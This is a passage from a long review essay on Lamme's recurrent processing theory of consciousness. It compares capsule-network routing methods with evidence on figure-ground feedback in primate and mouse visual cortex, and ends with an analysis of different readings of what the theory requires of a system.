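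They also tried to redraw digits that were not in the image. The network could not produce a 7 from an overlapping 5 and 0, although some of the strokes would have suited one. They think this is because the 5 and the 0 already accounted for all the strokes. Vision researchers use the term "explaining away" when evidence that one object accounts for no longer counts towards another. Routing does this by changing where the evidence goes, without changing the encoder's original description of the strokes.

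### EM routing

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaced the running score with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for finding clusters. Each capsule has a four-by-four matrix for its pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the viewer, and a separate probability that its part or object is present. A higher capsule corresponds to a bell-shaped cluster of votes. Each pass of the loop calculates every cluster's centre, spread and activation from the votes currently assigned to it, then reassigns the votes according to how well each cluster fits them.

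The votes are the data points in capsule routing, and they stay fixed during the routing loop, just as features do in slot attention. The network has several capsule layers, and routing into a layer starts only when the poses and activations of the layer below are final. Hinton and colleagues explicitly restrict the routing loop to changing the clusters and the assignment probabilities.

The researchers too speak of feedback, which each higher capsule sends to the lower capsules within its receptive field (the patch of the layer below that it reads). This feedback goes into the assignment probabilities. The researchers also considered sending more information down, by converting a higher capsule's pose back into a prediction of each part's pose and comparing this with the part's actual pose. They rejected this method because it would require inverting the learned matrices and repeating a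 multiplication in every round. Even this method would not have been feature-changing feedback, because the comparison would only have guided the routing and left the part's pose unchanged.

More rounds of routing help only up to a point, as with slot attention on everyday photographs. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles, the error rate was 9.7 per cent with one round, 2.2 with two, 1.8 with three and 3.9 with five.

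### Concurrent routing

Both methods finish computing a layer before using it to compute the next, so a capsule stops changing once the layer above it becomes active. Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) dropped this rule in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*. Their network makes a first pass from the lowest capsule layer to the highest, then repeatedly updates all the layers above the primary capsules at the same time. Intermediate capsules therefore keep changing while the capsules above them are active, which could easily be mistaken for influence from higher layers on lower ones if only the timing were recorded.

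The published procedure shows that they are not. Write P¹ for the primary capsules, P² and P³ for the next two layers, t for the round, and R for one routing step:

P¹ₜ₊₁ = P¹ₜ

P²ₜ₊₁ = R(P¹ₜ, P²ₜ)

P³ₜ₊₁ = R(P²ₜ, P³ₜ)

Any further layers follow the same pattern. Each layer's new state depends on the layer below and on its own previous state, so P³ does not appear in the second line. Running more rounds does not change this, because layer 2 at round t + 2 depends on layers 1 and 2 at round t + 1, and neither of those depends on layer 3 at round t. A change to any layer can therefore spread upwards but never downwards.

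Layer 2 changes from round to round because of its own earlier state. The routing step measures how well each vote from below agrees with the current pose of each capsule in layer 2, then applies a softmax over those capsules. If one capsule gains a larger share of a vote, the others get less, so each capsule's next state depends on the other capsules' states in the previous round. This resembles the effect of lateral connections, which Lamme counts as carriers of recurrence, so it could matter on some readings of his theory. But the influence stays within the upper capsule layers and never reaches the primary capsules or the convolutional layers under them.

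| | Dynamic routing | EM routing | Concurrent routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and primary capsules | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Intermediate capsules | None in the original network | Final before the next layer starts | Change in every round |
| Highest capsules | Change in every round | Change in every round of their own routing | Change in every round |
| What a higher capsule can alter below it | Routing coefficients | Assignment probabilities | Routing coefficients |

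Concurrent updating improved the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Tsai and colleagues' network reached 95.14 per cent accuracy, while a conventional network with roughly six times as many parameters reached 95.11 per cent. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of rounds, but not when they went back to finishing each layer before starting the next.

A fairly small change would turn capsule routing into feedback that changes features. The routing step for layer 2 would take P³ as an additional input, and a similar input to the encoder would carry the signal to even lower layers. Hinton's later proposal, GLOM, does include top-down input between levels.

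### Capsule networks and crowding

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte suggest that routing may still perform a function similar to grouping and segmentation in the visual cortex. The main evidence comes from crowding, the difficulty of identifying an object surrounded by clutter. *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) studied crowding with a vernier, a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. The observer looks at a point to one side of the vernier and reports the direction of the offset.

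People do this well when the vernier appears alone and much worse when a square surrounds it. Adding a row of more squares makes the task easier again, an effect called uncrowding. If stars replace some of the squares, performance falls again. These results are hard to explain with models in which each stage pools nearby features, because every additional shape should add irrelevant information. The usual explanation is that the matching squares form a group that the visual system can separate from the vernier.

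Doerig and colleagues trained ten capsule networks to identify the kind of shape, the number of shapes and the direction of a vernier's offset. Each training image contained either a vernier or a group of one, three or five identical shapes, never both. When the test images combined them, a single surrounding shape made the networks less accurate at identifying the offset. Several identical shapes restored accuracy, but mixed shapes usually did not. In a few mixed arrangements the networks showed uncrowding where people would not, apparently because the networks did not distinguish diamonds from stars and treated the row as a single group.

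The researchers reconstructed the image from the higher capsules to see how this happened. With a single flanking shape, the routing sent information about the vernier and the shape to the same capsule, and the reconstruction of the vernier got worse. With a row of identical shapes, many lower capsules agreed that a group was present, and the routing sent the group to its own capsule, which left a cleaner signal in the vernier's capsule.

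They then replaced the capsule layers with three other designs that had the same number of neurons, and trained them the same way. One was purely feedforward, another had lateral connections in its last layer, and the third had top-down connections from the last layer to the layer beneath it. The two recurrent designs ran for as many steps as the capsule networks had routing rounds. None of the three showed uncrowding.

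The third design passes the dependency test, yet it failed where one-way routing succeeded. So in this experiment feature-changing feedback was neither necessary nor sufficient for human-like grouping. We can't conclude much about feedback in general from this, because the top-down signal went back only one layer and didn't reach the first two convolutional layers, which correspond best to early visual areas.

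The way the researchers read out the answers also weakens the comparison. In the capsule networks, they decoded the offset from the capsule reserved for verniers. The other networks had no such capsule, so the researchers decoded the offset from the whole last layer, which also contained information about the flanking shapes. They reply that these networks performed well in training. But verniers always appeared alone in training, so those results can't show that the readout worked equally well when other shapes surrounded the vernier.

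Training also taught the capsule networks which shapes belong together, since every group they saw consisted of identical shapes. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that capsule networks explain uncrowding when they have suitable prior knowledge. They thought training on natural images might supply this knowledge without deliberate teaching, but at the time routing took too much computation to try it.

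Later work has weakened the claim that uncrowding requires a loop. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, started with a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Like earlier feedforward models, it showed no uncrowding, but purely feedforward models did show it after further training of the whole network. This suggests that the feedforward network tested by Doerig and colleagues failed at least partly because of the particular training it received. Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021), in *Shrinking Bouma's window*, tested models on displays with 284 flanking bars. The capsule network reproduced the human pattern, but so did two other models with a grouping stage, while the four pooling models failed. Success on crowding tasks is therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

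### Routing rounds and viewing time

In their second experiment, Doerig and colleagues tested whether grouping takes time. Five people judged a vernier in displays that lasted from 20 to 640 milliseconds. The vernier had either a plain vertical line on each side or a drawing of a cuboid whose nearest edge was that same line. The elements closest to the vernier were therefore identical in both conditions, and only the larger shape differed.

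In short displays, both kinds of flanker made the judgement harder. With cuboids, performance stayed poor up to about 100 milliseconds and then improved steadily with longer displays. With lines it improved much less, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The result for lines fits earlier findings. *Dynamics of vision*, a more recent paper on the timing of grouping, notes that showing a vernier between two lines for several hundred milliseconds reduces crowding only slightly.

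For the comparison with machines, the researchers trained 50 capsule networks on verniers, lines, cuboids and scrambled cuboids. They excluded those that scored near the ceiling or near chance for both lines and cuboids, which left 43. They then varied the number of routing rounds from one to eight. More rounds reduced errors considerably with cuboids but only a little with lines (p = 0.002 for the difference). The researchers suggest that many capsules across a wide area have to agree before a cuboid gets its own capsule, which takes several rounds. They think the lines group so strongly with the vernier that more routing cannot separate them.

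One-way routing can therefore reproduce grouping that builds up over time while every low-level feature stays fixed. Gradual grouping in people is not enough to show that early visual areas receive feedback, since a loop confined to later stages can produce the same pattern.

The correspondence between rounds and milliseconds is less certain. A blank screen followed each display, with no second image to interrupt processing, so the observers' brains could keep processing a 20-millisecond display long after it disappeared. Longer displays also gave them more input as well as more time. The capsule networks were trained only with eight rounds, so some of their early errors may come from being tested with an unfamiliar number of rounds. This can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to both lines and cuboids, and the lines improved far less.

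Doshi and colleagues found uncrowding in a feedforward network, which has no rounds of processing to vary, so their result does not by itself explain the improvement with viewing time. They suggest that in people, lateral and recurrent processes refine the inputs to the feedforward hierarchy, which then integrates them. Capsule networks have the opposite arrangement, with a loop in the later stages and no refinement of the inputs.

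## How feedback changes responses in early visual cortex

Doshi and colleagues suggest that recurrent processing refines what the later stages of human vision receive. If so, neurons in early visual areas should change their responses while the image stays the same. Physiologists can record from such neurons in animals. To tell whether a change in response comes from the image or from elsewhere in the cortex, they have to keep the part of the image inside the neuron's receptive field constant and vary only what that part belongs to.

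### One texture as figure and as background

Each V1 neuron responds to a small region of the visual field, called its receptive field. In *Integration*, Lamme gives a typical width of about one degree, roughly that of a little finger at arm's length.

In *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* (1995), Lamme recorded from V1 while monkeys looked at a screen full of short slanted lines or moving dots. In one display, for example, the lines slant to the right inside a square and to the left everywhere else, so the square looks like a figure on a background. A neuron with its receptive field in the middle of the square responds to the right-slanting lines there. In a second display, the figure is a square of left-slanting lines some distance away, and right-slanting lines cover the rest of the screen. The neuron's receptive field still contains right-slanting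 lines, but now they belong to the background. Exchanging the two slants in both displays balances out any preference the neuron has for one of them.

Figure-ground modulation is the difference between the two responses:

M(t) = F(t) − B(t)

F(t) is the neuron's firing rate at time t when the lines in its receptive field belong to the figure, and B(t) is its rate when the same lines belong to the background. If the neuron responded only to the contents of its receptive field, M(t) would always be zero. In Lamme's recordings, the two responses began alike, and then the response to the figure became stronger. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel* (Uejima, Niebur and Etienne-Cummings, 2020) gives the delay as 30 to 40 milliseconds from the first response.

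Almost every cell responded significantly more to the figure. The enhancement appeared at the figure's edge and well inside it, although the figure was much larger than the receptive field. When a neuron's receptive field lies in the middle of the square, it contains no edge, so only information from elsewhere in the image could make the neuron's response differ between the displays. The experiment doesn't show how that information reached the neuron. It could have come through feedback from later areas or through horizontal connections within V1.

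Some laboratories have had trouble finding the enhancement inside large figures. In one set of macaque recordings, V1 responses rose only when the figure was about the size of a receptive field, and the experimenters attributed the increase to nearby borders. The evidence for enhancement is more consistent in V4, a mid-level visual area.

Results in people are more mixed. In *Characterizing figure-ground response modulation in human visual cortex*, Olsson, Epstein, Lamme and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people texture figures for 250 milliseconds each and measured blood flow in V1, V2 and V3. About half of the small blocks of tissue that responded at the figure's location became more active when a figure was present, and the rest became less active. These results don't contradict the recordings from monkeys, because each block contains a very large number of neurons and blood flow is too slow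 to separate the first response from later ones. But they suggest that the human visual cortex doesn't simply respond more strongly to figures.

### From the first response to a filled-in figure

The cortex has six layers, and different connections end in different layers. In 2013, Matthew Self and colleagues used this to separate the stages of figure-ground processing. They recorded from all the layers of V1 at once while monkeys performed a figure-ground task.

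| Time after the texture appears | Activity in V1 |
|---|---|
| About 40 ms | Neurons in layers 4 and 6, which receive signals that come from the eyes, begin to respond. |
| About 70 ms | Responses to the figure's edges grow in upper layer 4 and the layers above it. |
| About 100 ms | New input arrives in layers 1, 2 and 5, and the enhancement spreads through the inside of the figure. |

Layers 1, 2 and 5 receive feedback from higher areas, so Self and colleagues attributed the filling-in to feedback and the earlier edge signal to lateral connections. This can't be proved from the layers alone, because both kinds of connection end mostly above and below the main input layer. The late input is therefore unlikely to be a delayed signal from the eyes, but it could in principle come from other parts of V1.

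*Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds in the visual cortex* (Van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order with somewhat later times. V1 activity reflects local features for the first 100 milliseconds. Between 100 and 120 milliseconds, it reflects a first estimate of figure and background based on nearby parts of the image. After that, the layout of the whole scene affects V1 activity, which is enhanced across the entire figure.

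Researchers can track the timing of feedback in people by measuring magnetic fields outside the head. Wyatte and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which V1 activity changed between 100 and 120 milliseconds after a target appeared if the subjects recognised it. The change came about 27 milliseconds after V1's first signals and 11 milliseconds after signals from higher visual areas, and it occurred regardless of where the subjects were attending.

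Attention produces a later wave of activity in early visual cortex. In *Parallel fast and slow recurrent cortical processing mediates target and distractor selection in visual search*, Donohue, Schoenfeld and Hopf (2020) asked 24 people to find a coloured letter among others. Activity related to the target began in high-level visual areas at about 185 milliseconds, reached V1 at about 235, and reached V2 and V3 only at about 260. The signal to V1 thus seems to have skipped V2 and V3. People whose V1 activity differed more between fast and slow trials also tended to show a larger difference in response time, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.40).

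### Interfering with the higher areas

A delay suggests feedback, but a more direct test, much like the dependency test applied to a brain, is to disable a later area and see whether V1 responds differently to the same image.

The first such evidence came from Lamme's work on permanent lesions. As Uejima and colleagues summarise it, damage to V3 or higher areas removed the enhancement inside the figure but not the enhancement at its boundary. They infer that the signal inside the figure depends on feedback from V3 or above, and that the boundary signal comes from V2 or from interactions within V1. This fits the layer recordings, in which the boundary signal comes first.

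After a lesion, the brain has time to reorganise, and the experimenter can't switch the damaged area back on. Temporary silencing avoids both problems. *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes* (2025) reports recordings from V1 in monkeys before and after V4 was silenced. The monkeys performed several figure-ground tasks that used different cues to define the figure. Silencing V4 changed mainly the late part of the V1 response, whichever cue defined the figure and whatever local features the V1 neurons preferred. The researchers concluded that the feedback is essential for grouping and segmentation. They also found that it has an excitatory and an inhibitory component, which begin at different times and cover different areas. The mixture of increases and decreases in people may have a similar cause.

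This is probably the most relevant result for a comparison with object models, because the experiment was done in primates and silencing V4, which is well above V1 in the hierarchy, changed the response in V1, the first cortical area. Some of V4's influence may have passed through V2, but that doesn't affect the dependency test.

Other ways of interfering with higher areas also change V1. Electrically stimulating V4 in monkeys performing a texture task caused little excitation in V1 but suppressed the late part of its response, more strongly for the figure than for the background. In contrast, stimulating V1 both excited and inhibited V4. Wyatte and colleagues describe an experiment in which cooling V5/MT, an area that specialises in motion, greatly weakened the responses of V1, V2 and V3 to moving bars, especially when the bars were faint.

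### Silencing V1 late in mice

Researchers have finer control in mice because they can use optogenetics, making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then silencing them within milliseconds. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained mice to report which side a patterned figure was on by licking one of two spouts. They then interfered with both ends of the loop between V1 and the higher areas.

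In one mouse experiment, researchers silenced V1, which receives the feedback, after it had responded for long enough to pass its first signals upwards. According to the institute's announcement, republished by Medical Xpress as *Feedback activity in the visual cortex is necessary for the perception of objects* (2021), the mice could still detect simple stimuli but not stimuli on a complex background. The announcement concludes that feedback to V1 is necessary for separating figure from ground. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because silencing V1 late also stops signals through its lateral connections and any signals it is still sending upwards. The mice's success with simple stimuli shows only that the first signals were enough for an easier task.

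Kirchberger and colleagues silenced the higher visual areas and found that figure-ground modulation in V1 weakened but did not disappear. The silencing may have been incomplete, or another source may have contributed to the modulation.

They also traced part of the local circuit. Neurons that contain somatostatin inhibit pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. VIP neurons inhibit the somatostatin neurons, so activity in VIP neurons reduces the inhibition of pyramidal cells. In V1, VIP neurons were more active for figures than for the background, and somatostatin neurons were less active. Silencing the VIP neurons reduced the figure-ground modulation. Feedback can therefore strengthen a response by reducing inhibition, without supplying all the excitation itself.

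It is unclear how far the mouse results apply to primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* tested mice, macaques, mouse lemurs and people on figures that moved in the opposite direction to their background. The primates could pick out the figures whatever their texture, but the mice depended heavily on texture and resorted to memorising particular patterns. Responses in the mouse visual areas also did not separate figure from ground across textures. So the mouse results are good evidence that higher areas can change V1 responses, but weaker evidence about how primates organise a scene.

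In another experiment, mice needed V1 for longer to detect the same visual stimuli when they also had to monitor a second sense. Late activity in V1 may therefore help mice reach a decision as well as separate the figure from the background.

### Anaesthesia, missed figures and masks

A late signal in V1 supports Lamme's theory only if it is present when an animal or person sees something and absent when they don't.

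In 1998, Lamme and colleagues compared V1 activity in awake and anaesthetised monkeys shown the same kinds of texture. Under anaesthesia, neurons still responded to the features in their receptive fields with their usual preferences, but the figure-ground enhancement disappeared. One would expect this if anaesthesia left the feedforward sweep intact but stopped the exchange of signals that follows it.

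But anaesthesia doesn't stop all such exchange. Wyatte and colleagues point out that local feedback between visual areas also appears in recordings from anaesthetised animals. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* lists many studies in which surroundings still influenced V1 responses under anaesthesia. The loss of figure-ground modulation therefore doesn't show that every form of recurrence stops when an animal loses consciousness.

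Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme reported in 2001 that awake monkeys sometimes failed to detect even a conspicuous texture figure. On those trials, V1's first response was normal, but the response after about 100 milliseconds lacked the usual enhancement. The enhancement could also occur without a report, and the researchers placed it between purely sensory processing and the decision to respond. Such correlations cannot show whether V1 itself is needed for experience.

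Researchers can use magnetic pulses to test whether late activity in early visual areas contributes to perception in people. Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012), in *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, disrupted V1 and V2 at different moments while people viewed figures that required them either to detect a border or to separate a whole surface from its background. Pulses between 96 and 119 milliseconds impaired detection of the figures in general, while pulses between 236 and 259 milliseconds impaired only performance that depended on separating surfaces. Early visual areas therefore still contribute to surface perception long after the feedforward sweep has passed, although the pulses cannot show which connections brought the late activity there.

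Masking, which shows a second image soon after the first, is a less invasive way to disrupt feedback. In one explanation, feedforward signals from the mask reach early areas before feedback about the first image does, so the two no longer match. Wyatte and colleagues found that masks impaired recognition slightly when objects were clear but much more when they were faint or mostly hidden, which suggests that recognizing difficult images depends more on recurrence.

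*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) used masking to test a more specific prediction. In the flip tilt illusion, a pair of dots, one black and one white, appears tilted at right angles to its true direction. This happens because some V1 neurons respond both to a black-and-white pair with one tilt and to a pair of matching dots with the opposite tilt. Other V1 neurons respond only to matching dots and could resolve the ambiguity. In Zhaoping's theory, their signals do not initially leave V1, and later areas obtain them through feedback. This feedback mainly serves the centre of gaze, so people normally experience the illusion only away from the centre.

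If masking interrupts the feedback, the illusion should also appear at the centre. Observers judged which way most of the dot pairs in a central display were tilted, with a mask replacing the display after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 or 100 milliseconds. They experienced the illusion when the display lasted up to about 20 milliseconds. In a model fitted to their answers, perception depended mainly on the feedforward sweep below 20 milliseconds and mainly on feedback above 30. These are display durations, so they do not mean that feedback reached V1 within 30 milliseconds.

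The experiment supports a role for feedback in what people see, but it is weak evidence that feedback changes early features, partly because it did not record neurons. Also, in Zhaoping's account, the V1 neurons that resolve the ambiguity can respond correctly from the start. Feedback makes their responses available to later areas, where they alter the weight given to each interpretation. So in principle, perception could change while V1's activity stayed the same.

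### Can the figure emerge without feedback?

According to the main rival account, feedforward or lateral connections create the figure signal and feedback only strengthens it. Its proponents include Hans Supèr, who had worked with Lamme on the missed figures.

Supèr and Romeo (2011), in *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*, simulated two layers of spiking neurons. Each layer had two maps of 64 by 64 neurons, one for the figure's feature and one for the background's. Each neuron in the second layer was excited by the neuron below it and inhibited by every neuron in the first layer's matching map. The figure was a 16 by 16 square, so it activated 256 neurons in its map, while the background activated 3,840 in the other. Second-layer neurons in the background map therefore received about 15 times as many inhibitory inputs as those in the figure map.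 This silenced them at first, while the figure's neurons kept firing. The network separated the figure from the background without any feedback because the figure was smaller.

Adding feedback from the second layer to the first changed the firing pattern from regular bursts to steady spikes. In the second layer, the response to the figure increased and the response to the background fell. Supèr and Romeo conclude that feedback probably boosts a signal that feedforward processing has already created. But in their model, the signal sometimes depended on feedback. When they reduced the forward connections to 80 per cent of their original strength, the network produced no figure signal without feedback and a strong one with it.

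They also cite evidence from animals. Inactivating V2, which supplies most of V1's feedback, did not change how V1 neurons responded to stimuli around their receptive fields. In a lesion study, removing V3, V4 and other higher areas did not affect the detection of textured figures. But the V2 result concerns influence from a neuron's immediate surroundings, which is different from enhancement deep inside a figure. The lesions also spared V2, and an animal may be able to detect a figure from its edge alone, which is the part of the signal that survived in Lamme's lesion work.

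Lateral connections are a more serious alternative. Supèr and Romeo give their usual speed as 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second and the range of suppressive influences as 4 to 7 millimetres. A signal would therefore take between 20 and 70 milliseconds to cross that distance. This range includes the delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds that Lamme observed, so the delay is compatible with either lateral connections or feedback. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* treats information from outside the receptive field as a sign of feedback, which is premature because lateral connections could also carry it.

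Van Ham and colleagues designed their experiment partly to remove the advantage that small figures have in feedforward models. They used strips of texture divided into regions of equal width, about five degrees each. Some regions were convex, closed or symmetrical, which are cues that tend to make people see a region as a figure. Ten people saw the closed regions as figures 92 per cent of the time and the convex ones 87 per cent of the time. Symmetry had no reliable effect, but people saw regions with all three cues as figures 97 per cent of the time.

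The researchers then recorded from 111 sites in V1 and 75 in V4 in three monkeys. The monkeys compared the contrast of two small patches placed on the strips, a task that did not require them to work out which regions were figures. The texture inside each V1 receptive field was the same for figure and background. Closed and convex regions still produced stronger average responses in V1, and the three cues together produced the strongest effect, which was significant at 26 per cent of the V1 sites. In V4, 49 of the 75 sites responded more strongly to figures and only four responded more strongly to backgrounds.

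Inhibition based on size cannot explain this, because the figure and background regions were equally large. Van Ham and colleagues doubt that any model without feedback can explain it. The result favours a source that can represent shapes, such as V4, but they did not silence V4. The effect in V1 was also small and varied between monkeys. Lateral connections between neurons that respond to the borders might still contribute, and the figures may have attracted some attention even though the task did not require it.

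Silencing experiments provide more decisive evidence than the shape of the stimuli. If feedforward and lateral connections produced the whole signal, silencing a higher area should leave V1's figure response unchanged, but it altered that response in both monkeys and mice. A weaker version of the rival account is still plausible: V1 and its neighbours detect edges and make a rough first division, which feedback extends and strengthens. This is compatible with feature-changing feedback, because an early response that feedback only amplifies still depends on a later stage. Even Supèr and Romeo's network therefore passes the dependency test once they add feedback connections.

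### How the changed response is used

The late enhancement occurs in the same part of V1 that gave the first response, so the brain changes the early description itself rather than writing a corrected copy elsewhere. Many of these experiments measured the combined activity of several neurons near an electrode, so they do not always show that a single cell responded twice. But Lamme reported the enhancement in almost every cell in his 1995 recordings. *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation* also measured single cells in V1 while silencing only the endings of fibres from V4. The cells' responses became weaker even though their local and feedforward inputs were intact.

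The change also depends on how the animal interprets the scene. Lamme writes in *Integration* that responses were always larger when a region was interpreted as figure, even where the local stimulus was the same. In *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1*, researchers placed a plain grey disk over a neuron's receptive field and varied the background around it. The response began late and was strongest in the layers that receive feedback. It was also stronger when the disk looked like an object in front of the background than when it looked like a hole.

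Van Ham and colleagues found a hint that such changes follow individual differences in perception. One monkey judged patches on figures to have higher contrast than patches on backgrounds, while another judged them to have lower contrast. V4 responses to patches on figures were stronger than those to patches on backgrounds in the first monkey and weaker in the second. V1 activity showed a similar pattern. Both animals had initially responded more strongly to figures, but in the second the difference had reversed by the time the patch appeared. The researchers were rightly cautious about the link to perception because they had only two animals.

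After feedback changes a response in V1, the new response travels back up the hierarchy. When researchers silenced the V4 fibres that end in V1, the effect on V1 passed back up to V4. Rockefeller University's *Our ability to recognize objects depends on prior experience* describes a similar exchange, in which higher areas influence what lower areas compute and then receive the result. Van Ham and colleagues suggest that this exchange could help people pick up objects. V1 represents edges more precisely than higher areas do, so an enhanced figure in V1 could guide exactly where they place their fingers.

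Every area that receives input from the changed neurons can receive the changed response, including areas that took no part in producing it.

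## What recurrent processing theory requires of a system

Lamme built his theory on recordings in which V1 neurons change their response after signals arrive from elsewhere in the cortex. These recordings don't show that every conscious system needs such a change. The visual cortex processes an image repeatedly, organises it into objects, passes signals both ways between its areas, contains physical loops of nerve fibre, and learns from what it processes. Someone who studies only brains rarely has to say which of these is essential, because brains have all of them, but a machine may have some without the others.

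Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Researchers developed most theories of consciousness to explain humans, so it is unclear how strictly to apply their requirements to very different systems. The paper lists recurrent processing theory among the theories that do not yet have necessary and sufficient conditions. Lamme's papers offer some support for at least five readings of the theory.

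| Reading | What a system needs | Main support in Lamme's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Any repeated processing of a perceptual input | His equation of "recurrent" with "conscious" (2006) |
| Organisation | Recurrence that groups features into objects and separates them from the background | His review of what vision can do when a stimulus is not seen (2020) |
| Exchange | Signals between higher and lower levels that change the lower level | His descriptions of recurrent processing (2000 and 2006) |
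| Hardware | Physical loops, as opposed to a program that repeats a step | His proposal to define consciousness in neural terms (2006) |
| Biology | Loops with further biological ingredients, such as synapses that learn | His argument from learning (2006) and his search for missing ingredients (2018) |

### Repetition alone

In 2006 Lamme summed up his proposal by saying that recurrent processing is conscious and feedforward processing is unconscious. This summary includes no requirements about levels, objects or neurons, so if it is taken literally, any system that fed its output back into itself while processing an image would qualify as conscious.

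Herzog and colleagues objected in 2007 that recurrence alone is far too easy a criterion to meet. Their "small network argument" is that, for each model of consciousness they consider, a very small network has the required property without being conscious. Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, those two neurons must be conscious.

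This is an argument against sufficiency, so it does not affect the case against slots and capsules. But it gives defenders of the theory a reason to prefer a more demanding reading. The exchange reading may not be demanding enough, since someone could call one of the two neurons "higher" and the other "lower". The organisation reading excludes the two-neuron system more clearly, because two neurons cannot separate a figure from its background.

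In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme grants that two reciprocally connected neurons are enough to distinguish feedforward from recurrent processing, and that a third is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence. Many theories therefore seem to imply a good deal of panpsychism, the view that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have conscious experience. Lamme asks whether to accept this or to look for further ingredients that would set a lower limit. Kozuch's *A new low*, a philosopher's defence of what he calls local recurrency theory, avoids part of the problem by treating recurrence in the visual cortex as sufficient only under certain background conditions, probably including some kinds of activity in the brain stem.

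Lamme's wording also counts against the repetition reading. He introduces the term in his 2006 paper by describing a process in which "high- and low-level areas interact". The dichotomy later in the paper is best read as shorthand for that description.

### Recurrence that organises the scene

In his 2020 paper, Lamme asks what the visual system can still do when a person does not see a stimulus. A visual function that continues without any conscious sensation cannot be sufficient for conscious vision, while one that occurs only when the person has a conscious percept is a candidate for what generates the percept.

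He sorts stimuli into four grades of visibility. Observers detect a fully invisible stimulus only at chance. They detect a subjectively invisible one better than chance, although they say they saw nothing. An unattended stimulus would be easy to see if the observer were not attending to something else. A stimulus of the last grade is both visible and attended. Feature extraction and categorisation occur at every grade, even under anaesthesia. Grouping and the separation of figure from ground occur only when a stimulus is visible, whether or not it is attended.

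Lamme relies partly on a 2017 experiment by Fahrenfort and colleagues with the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a triangle that isn't there. The researchers used control stimuli to separate the brain's response to the triangle from its response to the discs. Masking disrupted the response to the triangle, but an attentional blink, in which spotting one target makes people miss another shortly afterwards, left it in place. Lamme infers that masking interferes with vision itself, whereas inattention only stops people from using or reporting the result.

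This evidence makes perceptual organisation central to Lamme's account of conscious seeing, but it does not settle whether a system needs the organisation, the recurrence or both. Lamme writes that recurrent connections mediate the organisation, so the two go together in the cortex, but they may not in a machine. Doshi and colleagues' feedforward network reproduced a human grouping effect with no recurrent connections. If organisation alone were enough, the theory would no longer be about recurrence, and a network like this could in principle meet its requirement.

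On the organisation reading, a system therefore needs both recurrence and organisation, and the recurrence must produce the organisation. The loop can run anywhere in the system, so a late loop that grouped unchanging features into objects would satisfy this reading.

Lamme is fairly cautious about how much the review proves. He calls the link between organisation and conscious seeing a correlation, says it is hard in practice to show that a function is both necessary and sufficient, and acknowledges exceptions to the broad pattern.

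### Exchange that changes the lower level

Lamme and Roelfsema described the change in neurons' tuning in 2000, and in 2006 Lamme explained what it might achieve. Interaction between high and low areas lets parts of the cortex that process different attributes of a scene, such as colour and motion, share information widely, which supports grouping. If the interaction extends to the frontal and motor areas, the actions a person is preparing could also modify the visual responses. Lamme regards this as the neural equivalent of attention and of being set for a task.

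In these descriptions, activity at later stages of processing affects activity at earlier stages. Kozuch describes the process the same way, and Lamme's main physiological evidence, the late figure-ground signal in V1, is an effect of this kind.

The exchange reading is therefore the best account of what Lamme means by recurrent processing in vision. In 2006 he listed as an outstanding question whether the exchange is the part that matters for experience. Prolonged activity in high-level neurons always accompanies recurrent interactions, and the longer face-selective cells stay active, the more visible a masked face tends to be. Perhaps the prolonged activity could sustain the experience without any recurrence.

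Lamme treated the importance of the exchange between V1 and higher visual areas as a hypothesis, and he proposed an experiment that could overturn it. Experimenters would use magnetic pulses to interrupt the feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective cells in the inferotemporal cortex. If the cells stayed active but the person no longer saw the face, prolonged high-level activity would not be enough for conscious experience of it. If the person still saw the face, feedback to V1 would be unnecessary for that experience.

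### Whether lateral interaction is enough

Lamme counts lateral connections as recurrent, and a figure caption in his 2006 paper mentions "horizontal and feedback connections" together. It is less clear whether lateral connections alone would be enough.

In the main text of that paper, recurrent processing in which high and low areas interact seems necessary for experience. When Lamme restates the theory in 2020, he explains "recurrent" as "feedback, or re-entrant" and does not mention lateral connections. Neither passage supports or rules out a purely lateral system.

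The 2020 review has better evidence, because it describes features that influence one another without being consciously seen. Two identical grey patches can look different when their surroundings differ. Neural correlates of such effects appear in many visual areas and, to some extent, in anaesthetised animals. The effects also seem to survive masking, though not under the strictest criteria for invisibility. People with blindsight have damage to V1 and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but some report Kanizsa illusions when one of the discs falls in the blind part. Lamme concludes that local features begin to interact before conscious seeing, and that some of this processing may finish without it.

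Lateral connections are a natural explanation for how neighbouring parts of an image influence each other. If they carry these influences, lateral interaction can occur without experience and so is not sufficient for it. But Lamme does not say which connections are responsible, and feedforward or feedback signals may contribute.

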